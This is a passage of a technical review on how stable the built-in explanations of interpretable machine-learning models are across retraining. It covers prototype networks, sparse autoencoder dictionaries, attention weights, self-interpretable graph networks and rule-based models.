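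In *Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked whether their model's prototypes depend on initialization. The model, ProtoMM, learns from a smartwatch's pulse and movement sensors and uses 10,000 prototypes shared by both kinds of signal. They trained it on 794,872 half-minute recordings from 122 people. They plotted the prototypes for ten random seeds and described the plots as nearly identical.

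The plots use t-SNE, a method that flattens a space with many dimensions into two while trying to keep neighboring points together. It can distort the sizes of clusters and the distances between them. Even an accurate plot would show only the overall arrangement of the prototypes, because with 10,000 dots nobody can tell by eye whether a particular prototype has a counterpart under another seed. Mao and colleagues did not compute a matching score. ProtoMM's training also requires the prototypes to be used about equally often, which encourages them to spread over the data in any run.

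In describing the test, Mao and colleagues also do not specify whether they retrained the whole model for each seed; a full run took up to 96 hours. ProtoMM is an imperfect example of a built-in explanation in any case. For tasks such as detecting stress, they froze the signal encoders and fitted a separate linear classifier to their output, so the prototypes shaped what the encoders learned but were not part of the final prediction.

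*Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026) also deals with time series and relies on t-SNE plots of several runs. It reports that prototypes consistently align with the clusters of their own classes. Prototypes that represent classes should do this whenever training succeeds, so the result doesn't show whether the same patterns recur within each class from run to run.

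None of these four comparisons reports what share of the prototypes in one run have a counterpart in another. The theory and the training procedure make differences between runs plausible but do not show how large they usually are.

### Why averages over several runs are not enough

Researchers often train prototype networks several times but tend to report only averages. For example, Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet five times on each of seven image data sets. On STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, ProtoPNet's accuracy averaged 88.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Accuracy was therefore repeatable, but these figures don't show whether the five networks compared the photographs with similar prototypes.

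Averaging a measure of prototype quality doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a network has 2,000 prototypes whose quality scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If every run drew an entirely new and independent set of prototypes from the same distribution, the standard deviation of the average score between runs would be only

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{2000}} \approx 0.45 \text{ points}$$

A paper could then report a quality of, say, 70 ± 0.45, even if no prototype recurred. The small deviation would come from averaging over so many prototypes.

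Equal accuracy also does not imply similar prototypes. Mao and colleagues varied the number of prototypes in ProtoMM. The resulting model's F1 score for recognizing activity, where 1 is perfect, was 0.871 with 1,000 prototypes, 0.872 with 10,000 and 0.869 with 100,000. *OPAL* (2026), which proposes a new prototype network, reports that removing two parts of its training method preserved accuracy but markedly lowered the "consistency" and "stability" scores, both measured within one network. Both experiments changed the training setup, not just the random seed, so they show only that accuracy is a poor guide to the prototypes.

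The same kind of reporting occurs in medical imaging, a common application. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) used ProtoPNet to classify breast masses as benign or malignant. It averaged accuracy over five splits of the data, each with 844 training images and 210 validation images, but it describes the prototypes of only one network, which kept 29 of its 40 prototypes after pruning. Comparing the prototypes from the five splits would have required little extra computation, and a radiologist could have judged whether they represented the same signs of disease.

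Such a comparison would have to account for how much each prototype matters. Gautam and colleagues found that most existing prototype models contain prototypes that the classifier never uses. Unused prototypes could change completely without affecting any explanation, so including them would understate how well the explanations agree.

### Concept dictionaries learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder turns a network's internal activity $h$ into a list of scores $z$, one for each dictionary entry, and uses them to compute a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

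$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores in $z$ to zero. The common TopK version, for instance, keeps only the $k$ largest. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one entry, and training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. After training, people or language models label the entries by looking at the inputs that activate them.

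Researchers usually fit the autoencoder to a finished network, which makes the explanation post-hoc. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the autoencoder part of an image classifier. The later layers receive only the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, so the prediction depends entirely on the dictionary entries. These layers have no constant terms and act on any given image like a single matrix, so the score for a class is exactly the sum of the entries' contributions. In one example, an entry for the color yellow supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus."

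Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also propose a consistency score, but it measures whether a dictionary entry responds to similar content in different images. Research on retrained autoencoders is more relevant to whether the same concepts would reappear. A developer could fit a new dictionary to the same layer of a FaCT model using another seed. If it reconstructed the layer equally well, accuracy would probably change little. The new explanation would be just as faithful, but it might use different concepts. Most cross-seed studies retrain only the dictionary, and retraining the network as well could create more differences.

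### Dictionary size and training time

Small dictionaries can recur across seeds better than large ones. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* found that an average of 14 out of 15 entries matched between seeds, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compared dictionaries of different sizes for two models that turn text into vectors, and found that about 70% of the entries in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries.

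The paper offers an explanation. It assumes that the model's internal activity really is a sparse combination of underlying features. Under further conditions on the data, it proves that a nearly optimal dictionary with $m$ entries recovers every feature whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $T(m)$ is the total frequency of all features outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. Two nearly optimal dictionaries must therefore share these common features, whether they differ in size or only in seed. Larger dictionaries also have room for rarer features, about which the theorem gives less assurance.

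Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that dictionary size had no uniform effect on stability. They trained autoencoders on several language models and counted an entry as recurring in another run if that run had an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called an entry stable if it recurred in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 entries reduced the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% in one layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% in a layer of a small Pythia model.

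For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. They kept the data and its order the same, so the runs differed only in their initial weights. On average, an entry recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but about half the entries recurred almost every time and about a tenth almost never did.

They also compared ways of making the scores sparse. "Variance explained" in the table measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the layer, where 100% is perfect. Each dictionary has 16,384 entries.

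| Method | Entries active at once | Variance explained | Unstable entries | Stable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |

Allowing more active entries made TopK dictionaries less stable. The JumpReLU dictionary reconstructed the layer as well as the TopK dictionary with 80 active entries but had a third as many unstable entries. A developer can therefore make the concepts more repeatable without worsening reconstruction, although each explanation would involve more concepts.

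Longer training helps up to a point. In the same GPT-2 layer, the unstable share fell at first but leveled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter cut-off of 0.9 and found that the overlap between seeds rose to 19.8% after about 200 million training examples. For two runs with the same initial weights but different data orders, the overlap had fallen to 30.0% by then. Different initial weights thus produced more disagreement than data order alone, but starting from the same weights was far from enough to reproduce the dictionary. Match rates from studies with different training times or cut-offs are not directly comparable.

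Another way to get a stable dictionary is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from independently trained autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and started a new dictionary from the entries that recurred most often. After they trained it briefly, the new dictionary reconstructed the layer nearly as well as an ordinary one and contained fewer unstable entries. However, this further training made some of the selected entries less likely to recur.

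### Different entries in the same space

An entry can fail to recur even when the new dictionary represents the same information. Suppose one run learns three perpendicular directions, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another learns

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3}\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}\right),\quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

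These are also perpendicular, and combinations of them can reach every point in the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between an entry in one run and an entry in the other is 0.67, so no entries match at a cut-off of 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. They calculated the main directions of the unstable entries in one dictionary and used them to approximate the unstable entries in others. This worked almost as well as using each dictionary's own main directions. A classifier trained to pick out unstable entries in one dictionary also worked about equally well on dictionaries from other seeds. The unstable entries therefore tend to lie in the same region each time.

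However, that region is large. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the unstable entries occupy the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, while the same number of stable entries occupy about 620. A random choice of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of the variance, so the agreement is most informative when it involves only a few main directions.

They tested the mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Across retrainings, the autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time. Entries for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recovered much better than chance. This shows that a shared space can produce unstable entries, but it doesn't show that shared spaces explain every unstable entry in a real language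 model.

Explanations from a model like FaCT list individual dictionary entries. If a new dictionary divides the same space differently, the user sees different concepts, even though the network may retain the same information. An explanation in terms of the whole space would be more stable but much harder to understand.

The unstable entries seem to matter less on average. In GPT-2, they were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for each stable one to roughly equalize the total activity removed. Removing the unstable entries still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less. The largest contributions in an explanation may therefore be more stable than a count of entries suggests, although a rare entry could still be important for a particular input.

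*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image models, used a test based on the model's output to find entries that carry over to every other seed. These were not simply the entries with the highest cosine similarity, and on most autoencoders they accounted for more of the layer's variance than an equal number chosen by cosine. For built-in explanations, researchers should therefore check whether matched entries contribute similarly to the prediction as well as whether they point in similar directions.

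### Convincing labels for entries that do not recur

People read the label of a dictionary entry rather than its direction, so a good label could make an unstable entry look trustworthy. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with an automatic labeling method. A language model reads passages that activate an entry and writes a label describing what they have in common. It then uses the label to predict which other passages activate the entry, and the label's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

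As a control, they trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 whose weights were still random. The share of stable entries collapsed, as it should for a network that has learned nothing. Some entries still received high label scores, because even a random network carries information about which words are in its input, and an entry can respond reliably to a particular word. A high score shows that the description predicts when an entry is active, but not that the entry will recur or that the network has learned the concept.

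In the trained GPT-2, labels gave some indication of which entries were stable. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable entries as among unstable ones. Among entries with good scores, 38.9% of the descriptions for unstable entries contained the word "substring," compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Unstable entries often responded to fragments such as "Tro" at the start of a word, whereas stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles. After seeing labeled examples, GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, sorted 100 descriptions into the two groups with 88% accuracy. A developer could use such descriptions to identify entries that may be unstable, but would still have to retrain the model to find out which ones recur.

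### Labeled concepts in a language model

If concepts learned without labels vary between runs, one possible remedy is to define them before training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this on a large scale with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. They first built Atlas, a system that labeled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. Steerling-8B learns to predict these concepts along with the text. Its concept module sits just before the final layer, so the score for each possible token is an exact sum that includes the concepts' contributions.

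The labels could make explanations more stable because they exclude many alternative models. A model trained without them can divide its internal activity into whatever concepts help it predict text. The labels increase the training loss when the score for a concept such as "contract law" is low for text about contracts or high for other text.

The labels constrain what the scores mean much more than how the model uses them. Two runs could identify the same concepts and still rely on different ones. This seemed to happen when Feng and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models with different seeds.

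Steerling-8B also has a part that represents information outside the labeled concepts, and a residual that bypasses the concepts. In an earlier type of model that Madsen and colleagues describe, training encourages the unlabeled directions to be perpendicular to the labeled ones, but the unlabeled directions can still rotate among themselves, as in a sparse autoencoder. The more a prediction depends on the unlabeled part, the less the labels can stabilize its explanation.

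Madsen and colleagues trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power. With more computing power, the models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. Both trends are encouraging because the labels then determine more of the computation. But comparing models of different sizes does not show whether two models of the same size would explain a prediction the same way. Researchers could test this by training one of the smaller models with several seeds and comparing the concepts' contributions to the same predictions. If labeling makes explanations more stable, the contributions of the labeled concepts should agree more closely across seeds than those of the unlabeled part.

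## Retraining with a new random seed: models that select part of their input

Models that select part of their input are easier to compare across retrainings than prototype networks. A word in a review or a bond in a molecule is the same in every run, so researchers can skip the matching step. The first such comparisons involved attention, a soft form of selection in which a model weights every word instead of keeping some and dropping the rest.

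### Different attention weights, same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with the highest attention weights are the reasons for a prediction. Their main model reads a text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for the word at position $t$. It gives each position a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

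where $\theta$ contains the weights of the final layer and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

In one example, the model gave a film review a score of 0.01, a confident negative. Judging by its attention weights, the word "waste" was largely responsible. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed, searched for other attention weights that would give the same output, and found a set that emphasized the word "was" instead. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

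This is less surprising given how few constraints the weights must satisfy. Let $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ be the score of position $t$ alone. The output depends only on the weighted average of these scores, which is a single number. The film reviews average 179 words, so a review of average length has 179 weights that must satisfy just two equations, one for their sum and one for the average score. A bidirectional encoder gives even more freedom, because each $h_t$ also carries information from neighboring words. If every position has the same score, the weights do not affect the output.

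Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler model that processes each word separately. On the film reviews, its attention weights had an average rank correlation of about 0.65 with a gradient-based measure of importance, compared with 0.37 for the model that reads in both directions. Attention is therefore a better guide to which words are important when each word's vector does not include information from other words.

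Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a real model computes attention for every text with the same parameters, which it learned together with the rest of the network. They also had not measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so nobody could judge whether their alternatives were unusually different.

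### Attention in retrained models

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds and compared their attention weights. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the attention weights were surprisingly similar across seeds. On hospital discharge summaries, where the task was to detect diabetes, the weights for patients without the diagnosis were relatively arbitrary.

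The two classes of patients may differ because a diabetic patient's record usually contains a few telling words that any accurate model is likely to use. Other patients' records lack those words, and no particular word marks their absence. Loncour and colleagues found a similar drop in agreement for sentences that a model could recognize only by the absence of a name. The patient records are also much longer than the SST sentences, averaging 1,858 words and symbols compared with 19, so attention can fall on more of them.

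Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models with uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight. If such a model does as well as the ordinary one, the task doesn't need learned attention. Uniform attention did nearly as well on two news-sorting tasks, lowering the F1 score by 0.004 and 0.008. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both tasks from their later tests because, they argue, attention is not an explanation when the model doesn't need it.

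To find out whether a real model could have very different attention, they trained new models to imitate an existing one while attending to different words. For each text, training minimized

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the new model's prediction $\hat{y}_a$ is from the original prediction $\hat{y}_b$. The second term rewards differences between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. The table compares models trained with no reward ($\lambda = 0$) to models trained with a reward large enough to produce very different attention. Differences in attention are measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

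| Data set | F1, ordinary attention | F1, uniform attention | F1, rewarded model | Difference in attention, no reward | Difference in attention, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

Models can therefore have very different attention and almost the same accuracy. But models that weren't trained to differ from the original ended up much closer to it. Feng and colleagues found the same gap between concept models trained to be diverse and models that differed only in their seeds. However, the models here that weren't trained to differ are not quite ordinary retrainings, because they learned to reproduce another model's predictions instead of the true labels.

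The alternative attention also tended to be less informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed attention weights on a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbors. On the film reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with weights from an ordinary model, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different weights. Ordinary attention had evidently picked out words that are useful on their own. On the anemia records, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the ordinary ones.

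In these data, a greater need for attention did not come with more stable weights. On SST, learned attention added only 0.009 to the F1 score but was similar across seeds. On the diabetes records it added 0.069, yet the weights for one class were still arbitrary. The F1 scores measure performance on the positive class, so attention may help most with the diabetic patients and little with the others.

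### Making attention more repeatable

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained ten models with different seeds on most of the same tasks. They report that 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds on average. They do not state the measure behind this range, but elsewhere in the paper they use the Jaccard distance between the top 20% of words in each model:

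$$J = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This distance is larger than the share of words that change. If the two sets are the same size and share a fraction $s$ of their words, $J = 1 - s/(2-s)$. Models at a distance of 40% therefore share 75% of their top words, and models at 60% share 57%. Two random sets would share 20% and have a distance of about 89%. On this reading, the attention weights overlapped far more than random sets would, though they were far from identical.

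Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the models' accuracy. Madhyastha and Jain did not remove weaker models before comparing explanations, and the accuracy of one type of network had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on the diabetes records and 2.7 on a set of tweets. They found similar instability with two post-hoc methods, gradients and LIME, so it isn't limited to attention.

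Madhyastha and Jain's remedy is to average a network's weights as it trains. Earlier methods averaged weights only late in training, once the network was fairly good. Madhyastha and Jain include the weights after every small batch of data, and they replace the network's weights with the running average at the end of each pass through the data. A variant updates the average only when the weights have changed more than usual. Both methods work within a single training run, so the developer still deploys one model, and its attention is still part of its computation.

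Across data sets, averaging reduced the standard deviation of accuracy by 72%. In one comparison, it also reduced the divergence between different models' attention weights by about 60%. The top words also became more similar, which more even attention alone would not explain. It could explain the lower divergence, since two nearly uniform sets of weights differ little. Average accuracy rose on several tasks but fell from 87.4% to 85.9% on the diabetes records for one type of network.

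*SEAT*, short for "stable and explainable attention" (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), replaces a trained model's attention weights with new ones that meet three conditions. The predictions must stay close to the original ones, the most heavily weighted words must overlap substantially with the original ones, and small changes to the new weights must have little effect on the predictions.

SEAT can remove accidental variation around a set of top words that two models share, but its overlap condition means it cannot make the models agree if they started with different top words. Suppose two models have no top words in common, and SEAT keeps 80% of each model's own. The new lists can then share at most 40% of their words, the 20% that SEAT added to the first list plus the 20% it added to the second.

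### How graph networks select edges

The fullest evidence on selection across seeds comes from self-interpretable graph networks, which select the edges they base their predictions on. Such a network first computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's information with that of its neighbors. A small second network, the explainer, then uses the vectors at the two ends of each edge to give the edge a score between 0 and 1, and these scores are the explanation. The model multiplies each edge by its score, processes the weighted graph again and predicts the label from the result.

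Besides the usual sources of randomness, many of these models add noise to the edge scores during training, so the classifier trains on randomly sampled subgraphs. The seed can therefore affect which edges the explainer scores highly and which the classifier learns to use.

In their 2025 paper on redundancy, Tai and colleagues found that explanations can vary significantly when developers train a model several times on the same data with different seeds. They evaluated the same trained models, ten for each design, in a 2026 paper on self-inconsistency. The table shows the averages and the spread across seeds for Mutagenicity, a set of molecules that the models classify as causing genetic mutations or not.

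| Design | How it limits the selection | Accuracy (%) | Explanation AUC (%) | Average edge score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | No explicit limit | 93.0 ± 0.8 | 91.7 ± 6.0 | 89 ± 9 |
| CAL | Separates causal edges from others | 91.2 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.4 | 73 ± 15 |
| SMGNN | Penalizes the average edge score | 89.5 ± 1.0 | 98.1 ± 0.4 | 20 ± 5 |
| GSAT | Limits the information that edges carry | 92.4 ± 1.0 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 44 ± 6 |

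The explanation AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen edge annotated as important scores higher than a randomly chosen edge annotated as unimportant, so guessing gives 50%. GAT's accuracy hardly varied between seeds, but its explanation AUC varied by six points. GSAT was about as accurate, but its AUC varied by only 0.3 points. Two designs with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much a new seed changes the quality of their explanations.

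These figures measure how well each run matches the annotations, not how well the runs match each other. If every run had an AUC of 100%, they would all rank the same important edges at the top. At lower values, runs with the same AUC can make different mistakes. On Benzene, another set of molecules, SMGNN averaged 84.4%. A molecule with six important bonds and 24 unimportant ones has 144 pairs made up of one of each. At that AUC, about 22 of those pairs would be ranked in the wrong order, and they could be different pairs in each run.

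### Why a loose budget makes explanations differ

Tai and colleagues identified redundancy as the root cause of the inconsistency: the models give high scores to edges that they don't need. SMGNN's training loss shows how this happens:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \beta\,\frac{|G_s|}{|G|}$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the classification error, $|G_s|$ is the sum of the edge scores, $|G|$ is the number of edges, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes a large explanation. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a molecule has 30 bonds, raising an irrelevant bond's score from 0 to 1 adds only 0.003 to the loss. For comparison, a correct prediction made with 95% confidence has a classification error of about 0.05. If the classifier has learned to ignore that bond, the loss barely depends on the bond's score, so training only weakly favors one score over another.

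The initial weights and other random choices can then determine the score. Important bonds must still score highly in every run, because predictions would be less accurate without them. Suppose each run selects the six important bonds and a random ten of the 24 irrelevant ones. On average, two runs share about four irrelevant bonds, so their explanations overlap by about 64%. If the budget allows only two irrelevant bonds, the overlap rises to about 77%, even though the models are no better at finding the important ones.

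In their 2026 paper, Tai and colleagues give two reasons why a stricter budget is hard to choose. A budget large enough for a molecule with many relevant bonds is larger than necessary for one with few. Developers also tend to choose $\beta$ by validation accuracy, which favors weak penalties because extra edges seldom harm a prediction.

Too strict a budget causes other problems. When Tai and colleagues increased $\beta$ for SMGNN on artificial graphs, accuracy fell from 95–97% to about 93% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 81% at $\beta = 1$. The scores of important edges also became more dependent on the edges around them. If a molecule contains two groups of atoms and either is enough to predict the label, a strict budget forces the model to keep only one, whereas a loose budget allows it to show both. Which group is kept could then depend on the seed, much as the penalized additive models of Siems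 and colleagues each kept one of two identical features.

The average edge score is only a rough measure of redundancy. GSAT's average was about twice SMGNN's, but GSAT's explanations matched the annotations slightly better. GSAT pulls its scores toward a preset probability, so a middling score does not necessarily mean that the model has selected the edge.

### Combining explanations from several runs

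Tai and colleagues found that redundancy is hard to eliminate, but a simple ensemble reduces its effects. A developer trains several models with different seeds and combines their explanations, using disagreement between the models to identify unreliable edges. According to their summary, the ensemble made explanations more consistent and more accurate.

Simple averaging shows why this can work. If an irrelevant edge's score varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, its average over five runs has a standard deviation of 0.13. An important edge scores highly in every run, so its average stays high. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the runs share.

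In the 2026 paper, Tai and colleagues used ensembles of five models, which increased computation by about 400%. They report that CAL's accuracy on artificial graphs was 91.9 ± 11.7% for single models and 98.1 ± 2.1% for ensembles. The spread of nearly 12 points means that some single models trained badly, so this data set is a weaker test than the molecules, where accuracy varied by about one point.

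Like the averaged rankings of Caraker and colleagues, the combined scores summarize the training recipe rather than any one model. A developer would have to feed them into a classifier and deploy that classifier to make them a built-in explanation again.

### Agreement with a model's own second explanation

A self-interpretable graph network can also select different edges when it receives its own selected subgraph as a new input. Consistency on this test doesn't guarantee agreement across seeds, since one trained model might select a molecule's nitro group both times while another selects its carbon ring both times.

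Tai and colleagues attribute self-inconsistency to the way these networks process a graph, in which edge scores depend on the vectors of nearby nodes, and lowering the weight of some edges changes the information that reaches those nodes. They propose that some edges have a strong signal of their own, which keeps their scores high or low regardless of their surroundings, while the scores of other edges depend mainly on context. Edges annotated as important mostly kept their scores, and most changes were among unimportant ones. Tai and colleagues note that they infer the two types of edge from this behavior and cannot observe them directly.

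Since redundancy also involves unimportant edges, training a model to agree with itself might make it agree with other runs. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, tried this. They first train a model normally and freeze the part that computes the node vectors. They then fine-tune the explainer and the classifier with an added penalty on the difference between the first and second explanations:

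$$L_{\mathrm{SC}} = |G_s^{(1)} - G_s^{(2)}|$$

They show explanations from five independently trained SMGNN models before and after this step. The original explanations vary considerably and often highlight irrelevant structures, while those produced after fine-tuning look more alike and closer to the annotations. The example supports their idea but does not measure how much the runs agree across a whole data set.

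The later paper's figures are consistent with the example. Fine-tuning raised SMGNN's explanation AUC on Benzene from 84.4 ± 2.7% to 90.1 ± 1.6%. GSAT's explanation AUC on Mutagenicity rose only from 99.0% to 99.4%, but its spread across seeds fell from 0.31 to 0.05 points.

Self-consistency training needs a limit on explanation size, because without one a model can select almost its entire input. After GAT was fine-tuned on Mutagenicity, the average edge score was 99.99%, so the models selected practically every edge. Selecting the whole graph satisfies the self-consistency penalty because the model receives the same graph the second time and gives the same explanation. Runs that do this also agree with each other. Accuracy rose slightly, to 93.7%, but the explanation AUC fell from 91.7% to 81.8%. When Tai and colleagues added a penalty on explanation size, the average edge score dropped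 to about 10% and the AUC rose to 98.3%.

Tai and colleagues also use self-inconsistency to correct explanations without further training. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ the first time and $m^{(2)}$ the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\!\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.48, while an edge that scores 0.7 both times keeps its 0.7 and overtakes it. With one common type of graph network, this raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of design and data set, by up to 3.9 points, and cost only 4–6% more computing time.

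Combining five models generally worked better when each model's explanation was corrected first, so the two methods seem to catch partly different errors. For example, one model might give an irrelevant edge the same high score every time, while models trained with other seeds give it a low score. Checking the first model against itself would miss that edge, but the ensemble could catch it.

### Accurate graph models whose explanations are unrelated to their decisions

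Explanations that agree completely across retrainings can still be unfaithful. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many self-interpretable graph networks can be as accurate as possible while giving explanations that have nothing to do with how they infer the label. According to Tai and colleagues, too strong a penalty on explanation size can produce these degenerate explanations.

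This is possible because the explainer sees the whole graph before it selects anything. Suppose every molecule in a data set contains both a carbon–carbon bond and a carbon–hydrogen bond, and a toxic group determines the label. The explainer could select only a carbon–hydrogen bond if the toxic group is present and only a carbon–carbon bond if it is absent. The classifier could then read the label from the type of bond it receives. The model would always be right and its explanation would be very short, but the selected bond would encode a decision the explainer had already made.

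The selected bond is part of the model's computation, so it is still a built-in explanation, but it omits the part of the computation that used the evidence. A user who sees a carbon–hydrogen bond highlighted in every toxic molecule would draw the wrong conclusion about toxicity, and could not tell whether the model was using a sensitive attribute of the data.

A common test of faithfulness checks whether a model makes the same prediction from the selected subgraph alone. The coded explanation can pass this test because, given only a carbon–hydrogen bond, the explainer has nothing else to select, so the classifier receives the same code and returns the same answer. Azzolin and colleagues found that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect such explanations. A model can also pass easily by selecting too much of the graph. GAT's predictions on Mutagenicity changed in only 0.37% of cases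 when the model used just its explanations, but those explanations retained 89% of the total edge weight.

Two retrainings could also learn the same code, perhaps because one type of bond is easier to recognize. Their explanations would then agree on every molecule, and an ensemble would confirm them. A more direct test would be to remove the toxic group but keep the selected bond, since the prediction should change if the model depends on the group.

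### Selected words and short rules

Models that select words from a text can behave in similar ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe a 2016 design that learns to choose words and predict the label at the same time. Its developers compared the chosen words with passages that people had marked as relevant. Like the AUC for graphs, this comparison shows whether a selection is sensible but not whether it recurs across runs. If people marked ten words, one run could choose five of them and another run the other five, and both selections would consist entirely of marked words.

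Runs can often disagree in this way on text because any of several phrases could be enough to predict the label. For example, a negative review may call a film dull, badly acted and a waste of time. If a model must choose one of these three phrases and is equally likely to choose each, two runs will make the same choice only a third of the time. Allowing longer selections would make the runs agree more, but would also include irrelevant words.

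Short explanations can nevertheless be quite stable. *Self-Explaining Deep Models with Logic Rule Reasoning* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents SELOR, a model that explains each prediction with a rule made of simple conditions, called atoms, such as the presence of "delicious" and the presence of "friendly." On Yelp reviews, explanations from five seeds shared about 90% of their atoms, and about 71% of the explanations were identical.

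The two figures are consistent with each other. If each atom recurred independently with a probability of 0.9, a rule with three atoms would recur in full 73% of the time and a rule with four would recur 66% of the time. The changes therefore seem to be spread over many rules rather than concentrated in a few that change completely. Some of the agreement could come from words that are common in reviews.

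SELOR restricts its explanations in several ways, some of which probably don't account for this result. Its rules draw on a fixed list of atoms, but graph networks also choose from a fixed list of edges, and their selections still vary with the seed. Its rules are also short, but that alone could reduce agreement when several words are equally informative.

The more likely reason is how SELOR gets from a rule to a label. One part of the model selects a rule that is true of the review, and another estimates how often each label occurs among all the training reviews that satisfy the rule. A given rule therefore has nearly the same value in every run, and training selects for rules that score well by the same standard each time. In a graph network, the classifier learns alongside the explainer and can adapt to whatever the explainer selects.

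This also makes it harder for SELOR to use irrelevant words as a code. If the model chose "the" for every positive review, the rule would still apply to negative reviews that contain "the," so it would predict neither label with confidence. The seed can still decide between two equally informative rules, such as one based on "delicious" and another based on "tasty."

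## Retraining on a different sample of the data

Developers often retrain a model because new records have arrived, so both the data and the seed change. The new data can alter even models that don't depend on the seed, such as linear regression with a penalty on squared weights.

If a model also depends on the seed, the two effects mix. For an importance score $\varphi$, the variance across retrainings is

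$$\mathrm{Var}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\varphi \mid \text{data})] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[\varphi \mid \text{data}])$$

When models are retrained on different samples with different seeds, the total variance in their explanations is the average variance between seeds on the same sample plus the variance between samples after averaging over seeds. A researcher who trains one model per sample can measure only the total. Separating the two parts requires training models with several seeds on each of several samples.

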